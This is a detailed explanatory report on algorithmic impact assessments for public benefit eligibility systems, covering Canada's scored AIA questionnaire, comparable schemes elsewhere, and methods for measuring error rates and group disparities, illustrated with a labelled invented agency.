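# Algorithmic impact assessment for public eligibility systems: measuring harm and testing whether the institution can contest and stop the system

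## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and what eligibility systems do

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of an automated system's likely effects and the safeguards around it. A public body normally completes the review before using the system and updates it afterwards. This report covers AIAs of eligibility systems, which are software that decides, or helps officials decide, whether a person qualifies for a public benefit or service, how much they get, or whether someone checks their claim. Various countries use such software for unemployment pay, disability support, childcare subsidies and home care for older people.

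Much of this software is simple compared with current AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2024 that agencies were increasingly linking their databases to assess eligibility automatically, while their projects with more advanced AI tended to be small trials. The OECD (2025) listed client support, back-office work and fraud detection as the common uses of AI in social protection. An assessment that covered only "AI" would therefore miss many of the systems that deny people benefits.

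### Deciding, recommending and selecting

In some systems, the output is the decision on the claim. South Africa's social security agency launched its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 and relied on automated vetting to determine eligibility. The High Court later found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal will hear the case.

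Other systems recommend an amount of money or a level of support, for an official to weigh. Australia's home-care programme for older people, Support at Home, shows that such a recommendation can be binding in practice. An assessor interviews the older person and records the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. Two algorithms then set the level of funding and the priority, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, a French report on an October 2026 investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the watchdog over Australia's federal administration. The programme has eight levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* estimates that an error of one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The assessor cannot replace the result, even where it looks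 clinically wrong, so the software in effect decides the level. The Ombudsman has asked for a change in the law to let assessors replace it, Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports. It is therefore safer to classify a system by what officials may do with its output than by what the agency calls it.

A system may also only select claims for checks. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that picks claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. The department told IBTimes UK that staff will make every decision on the cases the model picks (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). Selection still burdens claimants, and most reviews find no payment error. The same article cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21 per cent of the department's reviews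 identified one, though that figure describes the review programme, not the model on trial.

### Coded rules and statistical models

Coded rules or a statistical model can perform any of these roles. With coded rules, programmers turn a statute or policy into conditions that a computer can test. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has begun to send banks a notice that works this way. The department supplies a list of indicators, and the banks flag the accounts that match. Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* gives the only two indicators the department has made public: savings above £16,000 for someone on Universal Credit, and signs of more than four weeks abroad for someone on Pension Credit. A flag prompts further enquiries and does not indicate wrongdoing, according to the DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*.

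Coded rules can also play a much more direct part in the decision. Caseworkers in one Dutch city use Avola, a "rule engine" that encodes the written law on welfare eligibility. Legal experts validate the translation from law to code, and the caseworkers make the final decision.

Developers fit a statistical model to past cases whose outcome they know, such as earlier findings of fraud, using the features that went along with that outcome. The model then gives each new claim a score, which nobody can trace to an article of law. Austria's public employment service had an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three tiers, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that its variables included gender and care obligations.

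Some tools fit neither description neatly. In the Australian tool, experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and the algorithm applies their scores. According to the Hindustan Times commentary, there is no public evidence that anyone has tested those estimates against the services people need and how people fare with those services.

Eligibility systems that apply coded rules can cause harm without predicting anything, even though a lawyer can read the rules. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. The state's automated system cut off her benefits in 2009 because she had missed a recertification appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated false welfare debts, also used a formula.

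Code can also change the law slightly without anyone amending it. Disability examiners in the United States must use a program called eCAT, which leads them through a five-step legal test screen by screen and produces the official explanation of the decision. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes an update that stopped examiners from inadvertently basing a decision on one vocational rule. The Social Security Administration reconfigured the software and left the regulation unchanged. The update may well have been correct, but Talbert worries that when the software blocks a line of reasoning, that reasoning never enters the record, so a court has no reason to ask about it and the applicant cannot challenge its absence.

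The best-known case of harm from a statistical model comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority's risk scoring of childcare benefit claims contributed to a scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. O'Sullivan (2026) explains in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the design penalised dual nationality and low income. The thirty benefits cases in *Beyond Explanation* (2026) include both kinds of system, with examples such as Robodebt and SyRI, a Dutch fraud-risk system that a court in The Hague found unlawful in 2020.

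Bugs explain only some of this. A system can do harm when it fails to work as specified, and also when it works exactly as specified. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessments across several fields, calls this the "specification dilemma." Testing for errors finds only the first kind of harm.

### From environmental statements to the 2018 proposal

The practice of assessing impact before acting is much older than eligibility software. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to report the results in an environmental impact statement. Many people credit these statements with making agencies more attentive to environmental damage and the public better informed, though they have not ended the damage. They can also miss harms. In Corpus Christi,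 Texas, the assessment of a highway plan failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and the residents won a settlement worth millions of dollars.

Both the credit and the Texas case appear in the document that carried the model over to software. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, published it in April 2018. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, laid out a process in five stages:

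1. Pre-acquisition review. The agency and the public examine the system before the agency commits itself to it. This holds however the agency came by the system, since police departments have received software and equipment as gifts and through grants, outside normal procurement.
2. Disclosure. The agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system" and describes the purpose, reach and timetable of each one. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and proposes how outside researchers will get access once the system is running.
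3. Comment period. Members of the public respond to the disclosure, ask for more and submit evidence that the agency may have overlooked.
4. Due process challenge period. If the agency has concealed a system or assessed it badly, and will not put that right, people can take the matter to an oversight body or to court.
5. Renewal. The agency repeats the assessment on a schedule, for example every two years, with new comment and challenge periods. Where nothing significant has changed, a minimal update will do.

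The challenge period gives the rest of the assessment its force. Reisman and colleagues feared that without oversight an AIA would become a formality that agencies complete and forget, and they wanted a successful challenge to be able to prevent the use of a system that fails the communities it affects. However, this challenge applies to the system and its assessment. For appeals against individual decisions, they say only that an agency "might want" to explain how to appeal, if appropriate.

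Governments mostly adopted the self-assessment version. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, drew on more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, with a focus on North America and Europe. It found that agencies had used most AIAs internally, often without publishing them or substantially engaging the affected communities, although in a few places, including Canada, the result determined how much scrutiny a system would face. This seems to have changed little since. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that many governance approaches still rely on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, and that evidence of what works is limited.

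An AIA is easy to confuse with related assessments and audits. A privacy impact assessment, which EU law calls a data protection impact assessment, covers the risks of handling personal data. Reisman and colleagues pointed out that it has no built-in review by outside researchers and no way for individuals to bring a challenge. A fundamental rights impact assessment checks a planned use against legal rights such as equal treatment. According to *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on aid allocation, the EU AI Act's obligations for public-assistance eligibility systems, including this assessment, apply from 2 December 2027. An audit either compares a system's inputs with its outputs to test a narrow hypothesis, such as racial bias, or checks the system against a regulatory standard.

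### Two groups of questions

The questions in an AIA of an eligibility system fall into two groups. One group is about what the system does to people: how accurate it is, whether its errors fall harder on some of them, what happens to their personal data, and whom it excludes. An error can be a wrongful refusal, which is a refusal or cut to someone entitled under the rules, or a wrongful approval, which is an award to someone who is not. Exclusion is broader than either because it means any loss of access by entitled people, including those who never apply or cannot complete an application and so are not counted in any error rate. The OECD's *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance* describes incomplete take-up of means-tested benefits as normal.

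Assessors can measure impacts carefully and still mistake them for harms. Data & Society distinguishes an impact, which assessors define so that they can measure it, from a harm, which happens to a person. In a hiring system, a gap between the error rates for men and women is an impact, and the harm is that a woman unfairly loses the job.

The other group covers what people and institutions can do in response. Contestability is an affected person's ability to learn of a decision, challenge it on the evidence and obtain a remedy from someone with power to change it. This requires more than an explanation. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) links explainability to understanding a decision and contestability to challenging it. An override is when an official replaces the system's output with a different decision in a single case, which Australian home-care assessors may not do. Stoppability means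 that a named body has the authority, information and working alternative it needs to suspend a system without cutting off the people it serves. That alternative, called the fallback, is the process that takes over during a suspension, with the staff, rules and data it needs.

"Institutional governability" is a working label for this second group, which covers whether affected people and responsible bodies can challenge, correct and halt a system in practice. It is not an established term in law or research. The concern is as old as the AIA, since the 2018 proposal included a right of challenge. Data & Society finds the same concern in impact assessment generally, which it describes as covering what a system does, who can act on that, and who should decide what the system is allowed to do.

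An institution can document the first group well and still leave the second unresolved. The Dutch city that uses Avola lists it in a public register of algorithms. The entry records that the city carried out data protection and fundamental rights assessments, and it describes the complaints procedure. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations mapped the system and its governance. Their maps revealed hazards that the register alone did not, including wrongful decisions that people would be unable to contest. Only eight people took part, and the hazards are possible events rather than recorded incidents. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study that found a similar gap in Canada's federal AI register, "visibility without contestability".

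For this reason, some conditions have to work as gates. A gate is a condition the agency must meet before deployment, however good the system's other results are. For instance, a low error rate does not make up for having nobody who can take over when the system fails.

### An invented agency

Real cases rarely have complete figures. An agency would have to decide every claim correctly to know exactly how many of its applicants are entitled. The worked examples therefore use an invented benefits agency that is about to automate its decisions. Its figures are also invented and stay the same throughout.

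| The invented agency | Figure |
|---|---|
| Applications a year | 100,000 |
| Applications from entitled people | 70,000 |
| Time for one manual decision | 45 minutes |
| Time each caseworker has for cases | 30 hours a week |
| Caseworkers who remain after automation | 12 |

The 70,000 are people who applied. Entitled people who never got as far as an application are outside the table altogether.

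## When an assessment is required and how Canada's is scored

If the invented agency were a Canadian federal department, it would have to publish an AIA before its system handled any real claims. Canada's AIA is a scored questionnaire that the department completes. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards the department must add.

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, requires departments to complete an assessment under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. New systems have had to comply since 1 April 2020. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review, and updated the questionnaire to match. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.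 The officials who maintain the AIA called it a work in progress in 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) is a draft amendment that is easily mistaken for the directive itself. It proposed that departments record client complaints and human overrides, and that recourse be "timely, effective, and easy to access". It also left out the separate clause on business continuity. The clause numbers changed before adoption. For example, the duty to consult lawyers is clause 6.3.10 in the draft but 6.3.12 in the directive. Assessors should therefore check the adopted text before relying on a clause.

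### Which systems the directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions. A system needs an assessment only if it meets all of them:

1. A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada child benefit, does not, and neither do the provinces, which run most social assistance.
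2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified an older system since then.
3. It plays a part in an administrative decision, which is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
4. It replaces or assists human judgement.
5. It is in production, meaning that it affects real clients. A pilot counts if it contributes to decisions about even some of them. A trial on sample data does not.

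The duty applies even when an official makes the final decision, because the directive covers systems that contribute to a decision (partial automation) as well as those that make it alone (full automation). A score, a recommendation or even a summary on an officer's screen counts as a contribution. The directive also covers systems that only select claims for checks, because the guide counts launching an investigation as an administrative decision.

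The condition about judgement is the hardest to apply. The directive covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, but the guide excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, such as a minimum age of 18. Systems that apply rules people drew up from their own experience and judgement are covered, so a Canadian equivalent of the Australian home-care tool, in which experts scored the answers, would need an assessment.

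Other cases are less clear. Omega Young lost her benefits in Indiana after missing an appointment. That may be a straightforward criterion on paper, but a caseworker would probably have asked why she missed it, and according to the guide, people usually apply rules with some understanding of the context. A department could describe the same software as an automatic check or as a replacement for judgement. Departments classify their own systems and can avoid the assessment by calling a system an automatic check, so a reviewer should examine the systems a department has left out as well as those it has assessed.

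A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception after its chief information officer and the responsible assistant deputy minister approve the request. The directive does not cover national security systems, although the guide recommends that departments follow as much of it as they can.

### From design to scheduled review

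A department completes the questionnaire twice, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It does so first at the start of design, when the team can still build in the safeguards the result requires, and again shortly before production, to confirm that the answers match the system the team built.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that many of the questions change tense between the two rounds. For example, the team states at design whether it will test the system's performance for people with different disabilities, and before production whether it has done so. Design-stage answers are thus partly promises, and comparing the two versions would show which ones the department kept. Outsiders cannot always make that comparison, because departments are only required to publish the final results.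 Some do publish earlier versions, such as Public Services and Procurement Canada's design-phase *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant meant to clear a backlog of pay cases.

The team should combine several kinds of expertise. It must consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage, before it builds or buys anything, and privacy officials should review the AIA before publication. Under the guidance, the team also involves specialists in Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for examining how a policy affects different groups. A team that does not consult claimants, the people the system will affect most, has to explain why, but the questionnaire lets it continue.

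The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official named by the head of the department, is responsible for all this. The department approves the final results and publishes them on the Open Government Portal, in English and French and in an accessible format. A system at Level II or above also needs a peer review. The reviewers examine the AIA and its supporting documents (Government of Canada, 2025), and the department publishes the review or a summary of it before the system goes into production.

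After launch, the department must review, approve and update the AIA on a schedule it sets, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems with high volumes, many clients, a fast-changing environment or a rating of Level III or IV. The invented agency, with 100,000 applications a year, would have reason to review often. The department must complete a new AIA if it extends a system to a new group of claimants or a related benefit, but not if it applies a security patch or retrains a model that still works in much the same way.

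The procedure resembles the AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal in its timing and regular renewal, but it lacks that proposal's public comment period and the right to challenge a bad assessment before an oversight body. The Treasury Board's secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments with the questions. Departments should have documents ready to support their answers on request.

### How the answers become a score

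The questionnaire has 65 risk questions, which raise the score, and 41 mitigation questions, which can lower it. These are the maximum points for each area on the Government of Canada's page of 10 October 2025:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk (raw impact score)** | **65** | **169** |
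| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and other mitigation | 37 | 65 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **75** |

The data questions cover matters such as security classification and the number of sources. They can add slightly more to the score than all the questions about how the decision affects people.

The mitigation points do not reduce the risk score one for one. They only determine whether the project earns a single deduction:

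- With fewer than 60 mitigation points, which is 80% of 75, the current score equals the raw score.
- With 60 or more, the current score is the raw score less 15%.

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. A project that scores 25% or less is at Level I, which means little or no impact. Level II, for moderate impact, starts at 26%, Level III, for high impact, at 51%, and Level IV, for very high impact, at 76%. Each band below Level IV ends one percentage point before the next begins, which leaves small gaps. For example, a score of 85 is 50.3%, which lies between Levels II and III, so its level depends on rounding.

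Suppose the invented agency's system has a raw score of 96 out of 169, or 56.8%, which puts it at Level III. If the agency has 59 mitigation points, the score doesn't change. If it has 60, it earns the 15% deduction, so the score falls to 96 × 0.85 = 81.6, or 48.3%, and the system drops to Level II. Points above 60 bring no further benefit.

The deduction lowers a project's level only if its raw score is not far above a boundary. On these figures, it moves raw scores of 44 to 49 from Level II to Level I, scores of 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and scores of 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. A project with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III however many safeguards it has. The maximum scores can change when the government revises the questionnaire. Adding two available mitigation points would raise the threshold for the deduction from 60 to 61.6, so a team near the threshold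 should check the current maximum.

### What each level requires

Some duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, testing, monitoring and telling people their options for recourse. Others increase with the level, and the table lists the main ones from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, before its 2025 amendment. Under guidance issued since then, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

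| Requirement | Level I | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | The system may decide alone | The same at Level II; a human at Levels III and IV |
| Approval to operate | None | None at Level II; the deputy head, who runs the department, at Level III; the Treasury Board at Level IV |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert at Level II, rising to at least two at Level IV |
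| Staff training | None | Documentation at Level II; compulsory courses at Level III; recurring courses, with proof of completion, at Level IV |
| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | An individual one with each refusal |
| Continuity planning | None | Recovery and continuity plans in case the system is unavailable |

When the invented agency's system drops from Level III to Level II, the deputy head no longer has to approve it and staff no longer have to complete training courses. Most importantly, a human no longer has to make the final decision. Peer review is still required, as are the duties that apply at every level.

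The difference matters a great deal to an agency that has already cut its staff. Even with no holidays, the twelve remaining caseworkers have 12 × 30 × 52 = 18,720 hours a year for cases. For 100,000 applications, that allows about 11 minutes per final decision, compared with 45 minutes for a manual decision now. At Level III, the agency would have to hire more people or accept very hasty decisions. It has a strong reason to find one more mitigation point, because at Level II it could let the system decide.

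The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early, and a project that has most of them does carry less risk than one that has few. However, the safeguards that earn the points may not replace those no longer required after the deduction. Better documentation of data quality, for example, does not give a caseworker the power to refuse to sign a bad decision.

According to the Government of Canada, carrying out the measures that a level requires does not change the level; only a new AIA can. But every project completes a second AIA before production. A team rated Level III at design could therefore add safeguards, cross the 60-point threshold for the deduction and drop to Level II, which does not require a human to make the final decision. Anyone reviewing a Level II result should recalculate it without the deduction.

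### A published assessment of unemployment benefits

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows the points beside every answer. It concerns Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit, and uses version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which is no longer current.

When new information arrives about a claim, officers recalculate the benefit. This has produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the files with no predicted change and send the rest to officers.

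The project scored 30 raw points, which put it at Level I. Its data accounted for 18 of them. The department rated the effects on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point for each. But it described the worst case as one in which a claimant is due a higher rate and the model marks the file as unchanged. It reported that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, but did not estimate how many people the errors would leave underpaid.

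Some of the answers are hard to defend. The department said that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points. It then said that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned a mitigation point. It explained its answers to three of the impact questions with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog.

Because the result was Level I, the department did not need a peer review. The procedure is weak here because a department's own answers determine whether an outsider has to check them. Publishing the assessment partly remedies this, since anyone can now find the contradiction. The assessment also describes real safeguards. Officers check a random sample of the no-change files by hand and recalculate any file whose claimant inquires. But Level I does not require the department to tell claimants that an automated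 system is involved, and claimants who do not know this have less reason to inquire.

### Unknown answers

Teams often cannot answer every question, especially at the design stage. The Government of Canada tells them to "select the lowest score option" when they don't know the answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it is imprudent for risk questions, because a risk that nobody has investigated gets the lowest available score.

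Not knowing the answers to risk questions can lower the score as much as the deduction does. If the invented agency does not know the answers to questions worth 12 of its 96 points, its raw score falls to 84, or 49.7%, which is Level II even without mitigation. A few questions can account for 12 points. In the Employment Insurance assessment, using several data sources added four points and interfacing with other systems added another four. A team that has not yet chosen a supplier might not know either answer.

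One argument for the rule is that it stops teams from guessing at the start of a project, and the second assessment should replace the unknowns with facts. That works for questions that building the system will settle, such as what it connects to. It works less well for whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, which may still be unknown at launch. The current questionnaire allows "unsure" as an answer to that question and requires an explanation, so the gap at least appears in the published form.

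An assessor can handle unknown answers by scoring the project twice, once with the lowest option for each unknown and once with the highest. If the highest options gave the invented agency a score of 96, its range would be 84 to 96. Since that range crosses the boundary, the agency should apply the Level III requirements until it has the missing answers.

The Government of Canada's public code for the tool writes each answer's weight into its value, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. In the sample question, "yes" carries 3 points and "no" carries 0. According to the start page of the older tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, users' answers stayed in their own browser and they could use the tool as often as they needed. A team could therefore try different answers in private until it got the level it wanted.

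### Recourse, overrides and fallback in the score

Four questions directly concern whether people can challenge the system and whether the agency can operate without it. The table shows where each question counts in the scoring and the points the Employment Insurance project received for it under the older version.

| Question | Subject | Where it counts | Points in the older assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
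| 5.8 | Non-automated alternative | Risk | No such question |
| 8.9 | Reversibility of the impacts | Risk | 1 for "reversible" |
| 12.3.1 | Log of overrides | Mitigation | 1 for "yes" |
| 12.10 | Recourse process | Mitigation | 2 for "yes" |

A project that answers "no" to the recourse question can very likely still earn the deduction, which requires 60 of the 75 mitigation points. At the question's older weight of 2, a project with no recourse process and full marks elsewhere would score 73, or 97% of the maximum. If it also lacked an override log, worth 1 point, it would score 72. The current weights may differ, but a "no" on recourse could block the deduction by itself only if the question carried more than 15 of the 65 points that 37 questions share. No single mitigation answer in the Employment Insurance assessment earned more than 2.

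Such a project would still breach the directive, which requires departments to provide clients with the recourse options available to them at every impact level. The published results would also show its "no" answer. But recourse has little effect on the score, so a reader who looks only at the level cannot tell whether the project meets the requirement.

A "yes" also establishes little. A team can answer "yes" to question 12.10 if a process exists, although it must describe the process or link to a description. Question 12.3.1 concerns a process for logging overrides. The older version also included a question on whether officials could override the system at all, with 2 points for a "yes", but the Government of Canada's 2025 question list no longer contains it. An agency whose assessors cannot replace the system's result, as in the Australian home-care programme, could truthfully report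 that it has a logging process even though it would have no overrides to record.

Question 5.8 covers whether a non-automated alternative is "planned and available" if the system is out of action for an extended period. This is the closest the questionnaire comes to addressing a fallback. It applies only to outages, but an agency might also need to suspend a system that is running normally and harming people. The only possible answers are yes and no, with no figure for capacity, so an agency with twelve caseworkers could give the same answer as one with two hundred.

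The team rates reversibility by choosing one of four options, from "reversible" to "irreversible". The rating should reflect what happens to the person as well as whether the agency can change its decision. Indiana could reverse its decision on Omega Young's benefits, but not in time to help her.

### Duties to assess elsewhere

Few other schemes attach a points score to the duty to assess. They differ in who must carry out the assessment and how much of the result the public can see.

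Article 27 of the EU AI Act, now delayed to December 2027, requires a public body to complete a fundamental rights assessment before it first uses AI to evaluate eligibility for public assistance. The body must notify a supervisory authority of the results. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, calls for ways to challenge the results and to hold a body to account if its system does not comply with them. It also calls for extra funding to cover the cost of public participation.

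In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, including AI used in decisions on benefits. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run Medicaid and food assistance. The Dutch fundamental rights assessment began as a guide for public bodies. In 2022, parliament called on the government to make it compulsory for algorithms used to evaluate people or make decisions about them.

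Some of the best-known schemes are proposals or voluntary tools. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* is a text that legislatures could adopt. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* (2021) offers a two-stage procedure, in which authorities answer a short set of questions to determine whether they need a fuller report. The New Zealand Government's *AIA user guide* supports agencies that have signed the country's Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment.

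| Scheme | Who assesses | When | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | At design, before production, then on a schedule | Yes, the final results |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most high-risk AI | Before first use | Public bodies register a summary |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Before deployment, with later updates | No general duty to publish it |
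| Dutch fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies | Before use | Varies; a register entry may record that it took place |
| European Law Institute | Public authorities, where a legislature adopts the rules | Before deployment | Yes, under the rules |
| AlgorithmWatch | Public authorities that choose to use the tool | Before deployment | The fuller stage produces a transparency report |
| Australia's federal AI policy | Federal agencies, for AI uses within its scope | Before deployment | Agencies publish a general statement on their use of AI |
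| New Zealand Government | Agencies that have signed the Charter | During an algorithm project | Largely up to the agency |

The most serious gap for benefits is in the definition of AI. The EU Act and the American memorandum both exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so a formula like Robodebt's would probably need no assessment under either. Canada's directive can cover rule-based software if the department accepts that the rules replace someone's judgement.

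## How to measure accuracy and bias in eligibility decisions

Under any of these duties, an agency needs to know how often its system makes wrong decisions, and for which applicants. The method is the same for coded rules and statistical models. The assessor defines what counts as a correct decision, has experienced staff decide a sample of cases independently, and compares their decisions with the system's. This gives error rates for all applicants and for each group. The agency repeats the comparison after launch.

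### What counts as correct

Reviewers can check a decision against the documents in the file or against the applicant's real circumstances. If an entitled person's payslip never reached the agency, a refusal is consistent with the file but still counts as wrongful. Indiana's decision on Omega Young, who missed an appointment because she was in hospital, would pass a check of the file alone. Recording the results of both checks helps identify the remedy, since a misread document calls for a change to the software and a missing one calls for a better way of collecting evidence. Neither check shows whether the rule itself is lawful.

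Developers of a statistical model also choose an outcome for it to predict, which may differ from what the agency cares about. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the next year, so that the county can house them first. Although high costs may well go with high need, young people may cost little now and suffer more over the long term, and women, immigrants and minorities may cost less for reasons unrelated to need. The tool could predict costs perfectly and the county could still house the wrong people first. Unless the agency chooses the outcome before developers build the model, the developers make that policy choice.

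### Deciding a sample independently

The assessor draws cases at random from all applications, including approvals, refusals and claims that people abandoned partway. Caseworkers then decide each case without seeing the system's result, which might sway them. Ideally, two people decide each case separately and a third settles any disagreement. The more often the first two disagree, the less precisely the test can measure the system's error rate. If trained staff disagree on 8% of cases, a difference between a 4% and a 5% error rate means little.

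The test takes a lot of staff time. At 45 minutes each, 1,000 cases would take the invented agency 750 hours, or 1,500 hours with two people per case. The twelve remaining caseworkers have 360 hours a week between them, so the two-person version would occupy all of them for more than four weeks. The test is much easier to run before the agency cuts its staff.

An assessor who wants to find more wrongful refusals can sample refusals more heavily, for example by drawing 500 refusals and 500 approvals. The assessor then needs to weight the results, because each sampled refusal represents 64 real ones and each sampled approval represents 136. Without the weights, the invented agency's wrongful refusal rate would appear to be about 10%, twice its true value.

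### From the table to the error rates

Suppose the test shows that the invented agency's system gets 5% of entitled applicants wrong and 5% of the others. Over a year, that gives this table, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | System approves | System refuses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entitled | 66,500 | 3,500 | 70,000 |
| Not entitled | 1,500 | 28,500 | 30,000 |
| **Total** | **68,000** | **32,000** | **100,000** |

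The system decides 95,000 of 100,000 applications correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. But 10.9% of its refusals are wrong (3,500 of 32,000), compared with 2.2% of its approvals.

The 3,500 entitled people who were refused make up 3.5% of all applicants, 5% of entitled applicants and 10.9% of refusals. The 5% figure is the useful one for an entitled person about to apply, while an official handling appeals needs the 10.9%. An agency can make its system look more accurate by reporting only the 3.5%, so an assessment should state which group each percentage is based on.

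Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If the system instead made 1,500 wrongful refusals and 3,500 wrongful approvals, its accuracy would still be 95%, but 2,000 fewer entitled people would lose their benefit.

### Breaking the rates down by group

The overall rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose the agency's 70,000 entitled applicants consist of a group of 56,000 and a group of 14,000:

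| Entitled applicants | Wrongful refusal rate | Wrongful refusals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 56,000 | 3% | 1,680 |
| 14,000 | 13% | 1,820 |
| **70,000** | **5%** | **3,500** |

The smaller group makes up a fifth of entitled applicants but receives 52% of the wrongful refusals. No one could tell this from the agency's overall figures.

The size of the gap depends on how the assessor expresses it. The wrongful denial rate is 13% for the smaller group and 3% for the larger group, which is a difference of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 4.3. If the agency reports correct approvals instead, the rates are 87% and 97%. The difference is still 10 points, but the larger group's rate is only 1.1 times the smaller group's.

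The difference and the ratio between two groups' rates can move in opposite directions. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model an agency that serves people in strict order of priority until its budget runs out. Suppose one social group has 90 high-priority and 10 low-priority members, and another has 10 high-priority and 90 low-priority members. With money for 150 people, 95% of the first group and 55% of the second receive help. With money for only 10, 9% and 1% do. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8, but the first group goes from being 1.7 times as likely to get help to nine times as likely. Moon and Guha show that in this kind of system the relative gap can grow without limit as resources become scarce. An assessor should therefore report both measures.

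Many agencies do not record ethnicity or disability, so they cannot calculate these rates directly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) offers a partial solution. It examines the education agency DUO, whose simple rule-based risk profile contributed to indirect discrimination in checks on students between 2012 and 2023. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The audit method sorts similar cases into clusters without demographic data and finds those the system treats differently. People still have to work out who is in these clusters and whether the difference in treatment is justified.

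### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Three common criteria define equal treatment differently:

- Equal error rates: entitled people face the same risk of a wrongful refusal in every group, and people who are not entitled have the same chance of a wrongful approval.
- Equal selection rates: the system approves, or picks for checks, the same share of each group.
- Calibration: a score means the same thing in every group. If the system rates some applicants as 90% likely to be entitled, then 90% of them are entitled, whichever group they belong to.

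A system generally cannot meet all three when the share of applicants who are entitled differs between groups. For example, 140 of 200 applicants might be entitled in group A, and 100 of 200 in group B.

If the system wrongly refuses 10% of entitled people and wrongly approves 10% of ineligible people in both groups, it refuses 14 entitled and 54 ineligible people in group A, and 10 entitled and 90 ineligible people in group B. So 21% of refusals are wrong in A, compared with 10% in B.

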